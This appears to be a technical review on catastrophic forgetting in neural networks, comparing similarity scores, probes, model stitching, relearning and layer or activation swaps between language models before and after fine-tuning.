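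Take four images, two from each class. In the old network, the first channel gives 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the second always gives 0. The update leaves the first channel alone but makes the second give 3, −3, 3 and −3, a pattern useful for Task B and unrelated to the old classes. CKA falls to

$$\frac{4^2}{4\sqrt{4^2+36^2}} \approx 0.11,$$

but a probe that uses only the first channel still gets every image right.

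A stitch's result depends on the old head. Suppose the head adds the two channels and chooses class 1 when the sum is positive. This worked before the update because the second channel was always 0. In a direct stitch, the sums are now 4, −2, 2 and −4, so two of the four answers are wrong. A per-channel layer fitted by direct matching would multiply the second channel by zero and correct all four answers. The same update therefore produces a very low similarity score, a failed direct stitch, a successful fitted stitch and a perfect probe.

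CKA can also stay high when the class signal is lost. If the old network had both the class signal of ±1 and the unrelated signal of ±3, and the update removed only the class signal, CKA would be about 0.99, but a probe would do no better than chance.

In real networks, CKA can also rank the damage wrongly. At block 3 of Davari and colleagues' VGG network, CKA was 0.66, more than twice the score at the ResNet's block 4, but the probe lost 6.1 points. The CKA scores come from Ramasesh and colleagues' training runs, so they may not correspond exactly to the probe results. However, Csiszárik and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch within a single network. They joined the network to itself and trained the stitching layer to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 for hybrids of separately trained ResNets, with almost no loss of accuracy.

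Measuring how far individual activations move has similar limits. In *Geometry of Forgetting*, Kazanskii (2026) tested whether the distance each image's activations moved during one pass through the training data identified the images that the network forgot, meaning those it stopped classifying correctly. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that the measure always ranks a forgotten image above a remembered one. The distance had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.77 on three image collections, but only 0.51 on a fourth, Split-TinyImageNet. On that collection, however, penalising movement away from stored activations reduced average forgetting from 56.9 to 50.9 points at the best setting tried. Movement can therefore contribute to forgetting even when its size doesn't identify the forgotten images.

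### What a good probe can leave open

A probe can find information that the network has never used for the task. Davari and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten groups of CIFAR-100 classes in an online setting, where the network sees each group's data only once. Its accuracy on the first task was 18.6% just after learning it and 12.2% after the tenth task. A new probe on the final network reached 39.8% on the first task, more than twice the network's original accuracy. Much of that score can't be a preserved ability, because the network didn't have the ability in the first place. Later tasks probably supplied many of the features, and the probe could also train fully on those features.

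With ordinary, longer training, the same kind of network's accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, and the final probe reached 64.8%. A version four times as wide ended with almost the same accuracy, 21.2%, but its probe reached 70.5%. Davari and colleagues conclude that wider networks forget less at the level of features, which they could not have seen from accuracy alone. But a wider network may also learn better general features from the other nine tasks. Hess and colleagues show how large that contribution can be in their comparison with networks that had skipped a task.

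In *The Stable Recovery Manifold*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on ten CIFAR-100 tasks in sequence. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 77.0% to 9.4%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. They also reset the classifier after each task by training a new head, and these heads averaged 69.6% on the first task. They describe this as about 70% of the original performance, but it is about 90% of 77.0%. The average also includes the head trained right after the first task, before the network had forgotten anything.

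The main directions of the final features had rotated by an average of 65° from their original positions. This helps explain why an old head can fail while a new one succeeds. Trivedi and Melwani compare the change to the motion of a rigid body, which an orthogonal stitching layer could reverse. But rotation alone would not lower CKA, which fell to 0.49 in the last block, so the features must also have changed in other ways. An orthogonal stitch might therefore recover only part of what a new head can.

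They also report that the information needed for recovery occupies a stable space of about eight dimensions out of 512. They got this number by counting the directions in a probe's weights needed to keep 90% of its accuracy. A ten-class probe can have at most ten independent directions, and nine are enough to reproduce all its decisions. A result of seven to nine therefore reflects the number of classes more than how compactly the network stores the old task.

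### A test in which the features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features that a network trained on photographs should have retained. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, avoided this problem by building artificial data from known features. A fixed random network turned each set of features into an input, and another fixed rule assigned its class. They then trained a small network on a sequence of tasks, replaying earlier examples. Its hidden layer had fewer dimensions than a task had features, so some features had to share directions, which is called superposition.

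To examine feature $i$, they gave the network an input containing only that feature and recorded its activation vector $w_i$. The length of the vector, $\lVert w_i\rVert$, measures how strongly the network represents the feature. Its overlap with the other features is

$$S_i = \sum_{j\ne i}\left(w_j^{\top}\frac{w_i}{\lVert w_i\rVert}\right)^2.$$

They measured retention by how each feature's strength changed over time, and fitted an equation relating that change to the feature's strength, its overlap with other features, and the time since it first appeared. Weak features with high overlap lost strength fastest. Strong features were more resistant, even when they shared directions with many others. Overlap tended to grow during training, but dropped briefly at the start of each new task.

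This suggests one reason why a stitch might recover some parts of a task but not others. A strong feature can survive in a direction it shares with other features, while a weak one is easily overwritten. But a weakened feature isn't necessarily gone. If its vector shrinks to half its length and nothing else changes, doubling it restores the feature. If other features now produce larger signals in the same direction, doubling strengthens those signals too, and recovery becomes much harder. The experiment had no stitches or probes that could distinguish these cases, and its features are much simpler than those in photographs. The networks also trained with replay, so the results may not apply to updates that never revisit old examples.

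### How quickly can the network relearn?

If a task has left useful traces in the weights, the network may relearn it faster than it first learned it. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) traces this idea to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, whose measure of relearning was the first formal measure of forgetting in psychology. Hetherington and Seidenberg applied it to neural networks in 1989. The usual measure is the share of training saved:

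$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{\text{steps to relearn}}{\text{steps to learn at first}}.$$

Relearning can detect traces that every stitch at a given cut would miss, because it can change all the layers. In principle, it could repair a shifted feature, a nonlinear change and a set of stale averages at the same time. It can also work with little data. Palit and colleagues cite work in which brief training on a few old examples reversed forgetting in language models that had lost their alignment with a task but kept the underlying knowledge.

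Fast relearning, like a successful stitch, needs to be compared with a network trained only on Task B. Suppose a network takes 40 passes through the data to learn Task A and only 10 to relearn it after training on Task B, a saving of 75%. If a network trained only on Task B learns Task A in 12 passes, most of that saving comes from general features. Having learned Task A before saves only two of those 12 passes, or 17%.

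Ramasesh and colleagues trained networks for 90 passes on one set of five CIFAR-10 classes, 90 on the other set and 90 more on the first. Accuracy on the first set recovered quickly, and in the ResNet it then rose above that of a network trained on the first set for all 270 passes. Training on the second set had improved the network's performance on the first, so the speed of relearning can't be a measure of memory alone.

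Most studies of stitching and forgetting use only two tasks, which may make forgetting look unusually severe. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a network learned ten tasks, adding one at a time and retraining on the earlier ones. The amount of retraining needed to bring an old task back to the required accuracy fell roughly as a power of the number of times the network had trained on it. Learning the second task interfered strongly with the first, but later additions did not have the same effect, and by the last few rounds the network hardly forgot the first task at all.

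## What is known about splicing language models before and after fine-tuning?

No published study appears to have trained a language model on one task, fine-tuned it on another, and scored a hybrid of the two versions on the first task. The closest is Jochen Laubrock's *Represented but misread*, which joined models from before and after fine-tuning and scored the hybrids on a judgment that fine-tuning had made worse. Other researchers have spliced such pairs without studying forgetting, or have used other methods to look for forgotten knowledge.

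### Where to cut, and what to score

Most current language models are transformers, built as a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feedforward network (MLP) then processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to a running vector for the token, called the residual stream. *MoRFI* (2026) gives the equations for block $\ell$:

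$$b^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}\bigl(\text{LayerNorm}(h^{\ell-1})\bigr), \qquad h^{\ell} = b^{\ell} + \text{MLP}\bigl(\text{LayerNorm}(b^{\ell})\bigr).$$

The boundary between two blocks is a natural cut point because the later blocks receive only the earlier blocks' output vectors. LayerNorm also computes its statistics anew for each token, so it has no stored averages that could become outdated.

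The residual stream may also keep the coordinates of the original and updated models aligned. Every block adds to the same vector and every later block uses the result, so reordering the channels would require matching changes throughout the model, not just in the next layer. A short fine-tuning run is unlikely to make those changes. Alignment still isn't guaranteed, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites work on Gemma v1 2B in which a dictionary of features learned from the original model reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly.

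An affine stitching layer applies the same map to every token. If each token's vector has 4,000 entries, the layer has about 16 million adjustable numbers, which give it ample capacity to exploit substitute cues. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between small and large models of the same family. They used direct matching, with a penalty that pushed the maps in the two directions to undo each other. The table gives the average next-token cross-entropy (lower is better).

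| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small early, large late | Large early, small late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

No hybrid performed better than the weaker of the two models it combined. A rise in loss from 2.36 to 3.28 is equivalent to going from a choice among about 11 equally likely tokens to a choice among about 27. Neither model in a pair is an earlier version of the other, so these results concern only compatibility.

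Average next-token loss is also a poor measure of how well a hybrid would generate text. A model generates text by adding its own predictions to its input, so one wrong token can lead to others. If a hybrid had an independent 1% chance of making a harmful error at each token, it would finish only 13% of 200-token answers without one. Most of the studies below avoid this problem by scoring a single word, but their results don't show whether the hybrid could have produced a whole answer.

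Task A is also harder to define for a language model, because it often covers everything the model learned in pre-training, whereas an image classifier's old task is a list of classes with a test set. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) separately scores general tasks posed directly, the same tasks with examples in the prompt, and the tasks used in fine-tuning. A model might fail a task posed directly but succeed when given examples, so the measured forgetting, and therefore the recovery rate, depends on the test.

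### A judgment that fine-tuning made worse

Laubrock took two open models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, and stitched together each one's released versions from before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. The models had to judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. The score, $d'$, measures how consistently a model favors the answer "AI" more strongly for AI texts than for human ones. It is zero at chance and negative if the model tends to favor "AI" more strongly for the human texts.

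On 238 textbook summaries, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered Apertus's score from 0.43 to −0.04. Given one AI text and one human text, the model would order them correctly about 62% of the time before SFT and about 49% after. The table shows direct stitches of the two versions, with the number of early layers, out of 32, in brackets.

| Model | Old | Updated | Updated early, old late | Old early, updated late |
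|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.50 (8) | 0.59 (8) |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.48 (6) | −0.01 (16) |

Putting the old early layers back restored the judgment, but putting the old late layers back did not. In this respect the update resembles the change of weather that Kalb and Beyerer studied more than their addition of new classes. OLMo 2 is weaker evidence because the old version was already slightly below chance and had little ability to lose.

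Linear probes two thirds of the way up the network separated the summaries well in every version, with a $d'$ of at least 2.36, so the failed stitches don't mean that the updated models had lost the information. At the tokens of the text itself, probes trained on the old version also worked on the final one with little loss. However, these results don't show that the models retained an ability, because simple word counts also separated the summaries almost perfectly, and the old models had hardly used this information in their answers.

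Apertus's score of −0.50 is also odd because it is well below both parents' scores. To check whether stitching itself was doing damage, Laubrock tested the same hybrids on a task that SFT had barely affected, judging whether factual statements were true. No hybrid scored more than 0.08 outside its parents' range, and the hybrids also predicted ordinary text well, so the halves are broadly compatible. However, the models were good at the factual task and close to chance on the summaries, where a small disturbance can reorder many texts. Laubrock notes that a better control would be another near-chance judgment that SFT had not changed, but did not run one.

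Only half of the pattern recurred on short chat messages. Old early layers again removed most or all of the effect of SFT, but producing the effect now took 16 updated early layers instead of eight. SFT had also improved OLMo 2's judgment of the chats while worsening its judgment of the summaries, so even for an ability this narrow, whether the model has forgotten anything depends on the texts in the test.

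### Replacing only some activations

Activation patching records activations in one run of a model and inserts them into another run. A direct stitch between two versions of a model does this at every token, replacing the receiver's residual stream with the sender's. Patching only some tokens can show which of them carry the effect of an update.

Halfway through Apertus's layers, Laubrock replaced the fine-tuned model's activations for the summary with the original model's, and the score stayed near chance at −0.11. Replacing the activations for the question that followed raised the score to 0.41, almost the original level. At this depth, SFT had changed how the model used the text when answering much more than how it represented the text. In earlier layers, the summary tokens also accounted for part of the difference. An ordinary stitch replaces the activations for both kinds of token together,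 so it can't separate their effects.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues patched individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. The task was to read a list of objects in seven labelled boxes and say what one box contained. Llama-7B got 66% right, while Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic, both got 82%.

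In Llama-7B, a circuit of 72 attention heads matched the whole model's accuracy when every other head's output was replaced with its average. The same 72 heads scored 73% and 72% in two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, so fine-tuning had kept most of the mechanism and added to it. In a second experiment, Llama-7B and a fine-tuned version ran on the same input, and the outputs of selected heads were copied from the fine-tuned version into Llama-7B. Copying one group, which fetches the name of the object, raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

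But that group's output already contains the answer, so the old model has little left to compute. Copying an earlier group, which passes along the object's position in the list, gives better evidence of compatibility because the old heads must use the updated signal to find the object. This also improved Llama-7B substantially. Neither result tests recovery from forgetting, because fine-tuning had improved performance on the task.

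Other studies disagree on how freely the halves of two versions of a model can be swapped. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) reports that a change learned in the late layers can depend on changes in the same model's early layers. The strength of this dependence varied between released models, and even between two models fine-tuned to give identical answers to different cues. But *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) patched activations for the carried digit in arithmetic and found that it made almost no difference whether the early and late layers came from the same version. That exploratory test used 15 pairs of problems and could have missed a modest effect.

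Engineers have tried a related splice to save computation. A transformer stores vectors called keys and values for each token it processes, and it uses this KV cache when processing later tokens. If one version of a model could use another's cache, it would not have to reprocess text the other had already processed. In *DroidSpeak* (2024), reusing the whole cache between fine-tuned versions greatly reduced accuracy, but for most pairs only a few layers were sensitive to the exchange.

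*Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) reports that the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0% at retrieving a value hidden in a long text, because it usually restated the question. With the post-trained version's cache, it scored 91% on texts of about 2,000 tokens and 35% at 32,000. The old weights could evidently use the updated activations, though less reliably in longer texts. But the ability came from the newer version, and the older one had not shown it, so this result too is evidence only of compatibility.

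A trained adapter, much like a stitching layer, can repair direct reuse of the cache. *KVShareArena* (2026) finds that such an adapter, like Chaudhury's transport keys, may need refitting for each new version of the model that writes the cache.

### Swapping whole layers

In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) combined layers from two fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B. One copy had been trained on maths problems in English, the other on general instructions in a second language. They took the middle layers from the maths model, and the bottom few layers from the second-language model, along with one or two top layers in most set-ups. The table gives average percentage scores on maths problems in the second language.

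| Language | Original | Language model | Maths model | Layer swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.5 |

The hybrids beat both parent models in Swahili and Telugu but not in Bengali or Japanese. They needed no fitted layer at the joins. Bandarkar and colleagues had expected to need a buffer of averaged layers there, but it gave no significant benefit. They think this is because fine-tuning was short, on 30,000 to 40,000 examples, and expect that models trained for longer would need a buffer.

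A preliminary experiment came closer to a test of forgetting. The first five and last two layers of the maths model were reset to their values from before fine-tuning, creating a direct stitch of the old and updated models with two joins. The model kept its improved maths scores. Maths training had changed the top layers considerably but had barely changed the lower half of the network, so resetting the bottom layers was a mild intervention. The scores measured the new ability, so the result again shows only that the layers are compatible. Scoring the same hybrid on an ability that the maths training had harmed would test retention.

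### Knowledge that survives without a splice

The best evidence that fine-tuned language models retain what they seem to forget comes from experiments that did not splice models. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

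They then briefly retrained the updated model on the questions about half of the old people and tested it on the other half. It scored nearly 100% when the retraining began just after the collapse, and 96% when it began at the end of the new training. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the model couldn't have relearned these facts and must have kept them in its weights. The result doesn't show that it also kept the skill of answering questions about them, because the retraining taught that skill again.

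Zheng and colleagues trace much of the damage to the bottom layers. Freezing those layers during the new training raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried that don't use stored data reached at most 22%. If they are right, a model that combines the old bottom layers with the updated top layers should answer many of the old questions without retraining, but nobody appears to have built one.

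Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a model pre-trained on real text, using an edit like the one in their biography experiments. They fine-tuned the model on new facts and tracked real-world facts it could recall beforehand. They then removed the strongest single direction from the change to each weight matrix in the transformer blocks. This restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edited model lost some of the new facts, but it still recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the point in fine-tuning when it recalled equally many new ones. The edit therefore did more than return the model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning. It uses no old examples and fits nothing to labels, so it can't have retrained the model on the old facts.

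*HyperRepair* (2026) recovers general abilities in a different way, by adding a small network alongside the frozen fine-tuned weights. This is weaker evidence of retention, because the added network might supply some of those abilities.

Whether such knowledge survives may depend on the length of the update. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of these expansions. The models soon stopped producing the missing expansions, but still treated them as equivalent to the others when they appeared in the input. They lost this second ability only after orders of magnitude more training. Halving the learning rate would roughly double the time to the first loss and quadruple the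 time to the second. A model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

A stitch made soon after a behaviour disappears might therefore succeed even if one made much later would fail. But Luo and colleagues compared different inputs within the same model, so their measure would stay high if all the activations had moved together. A direct stitch to the old late layers could then fail long before the model lost the equivalence.
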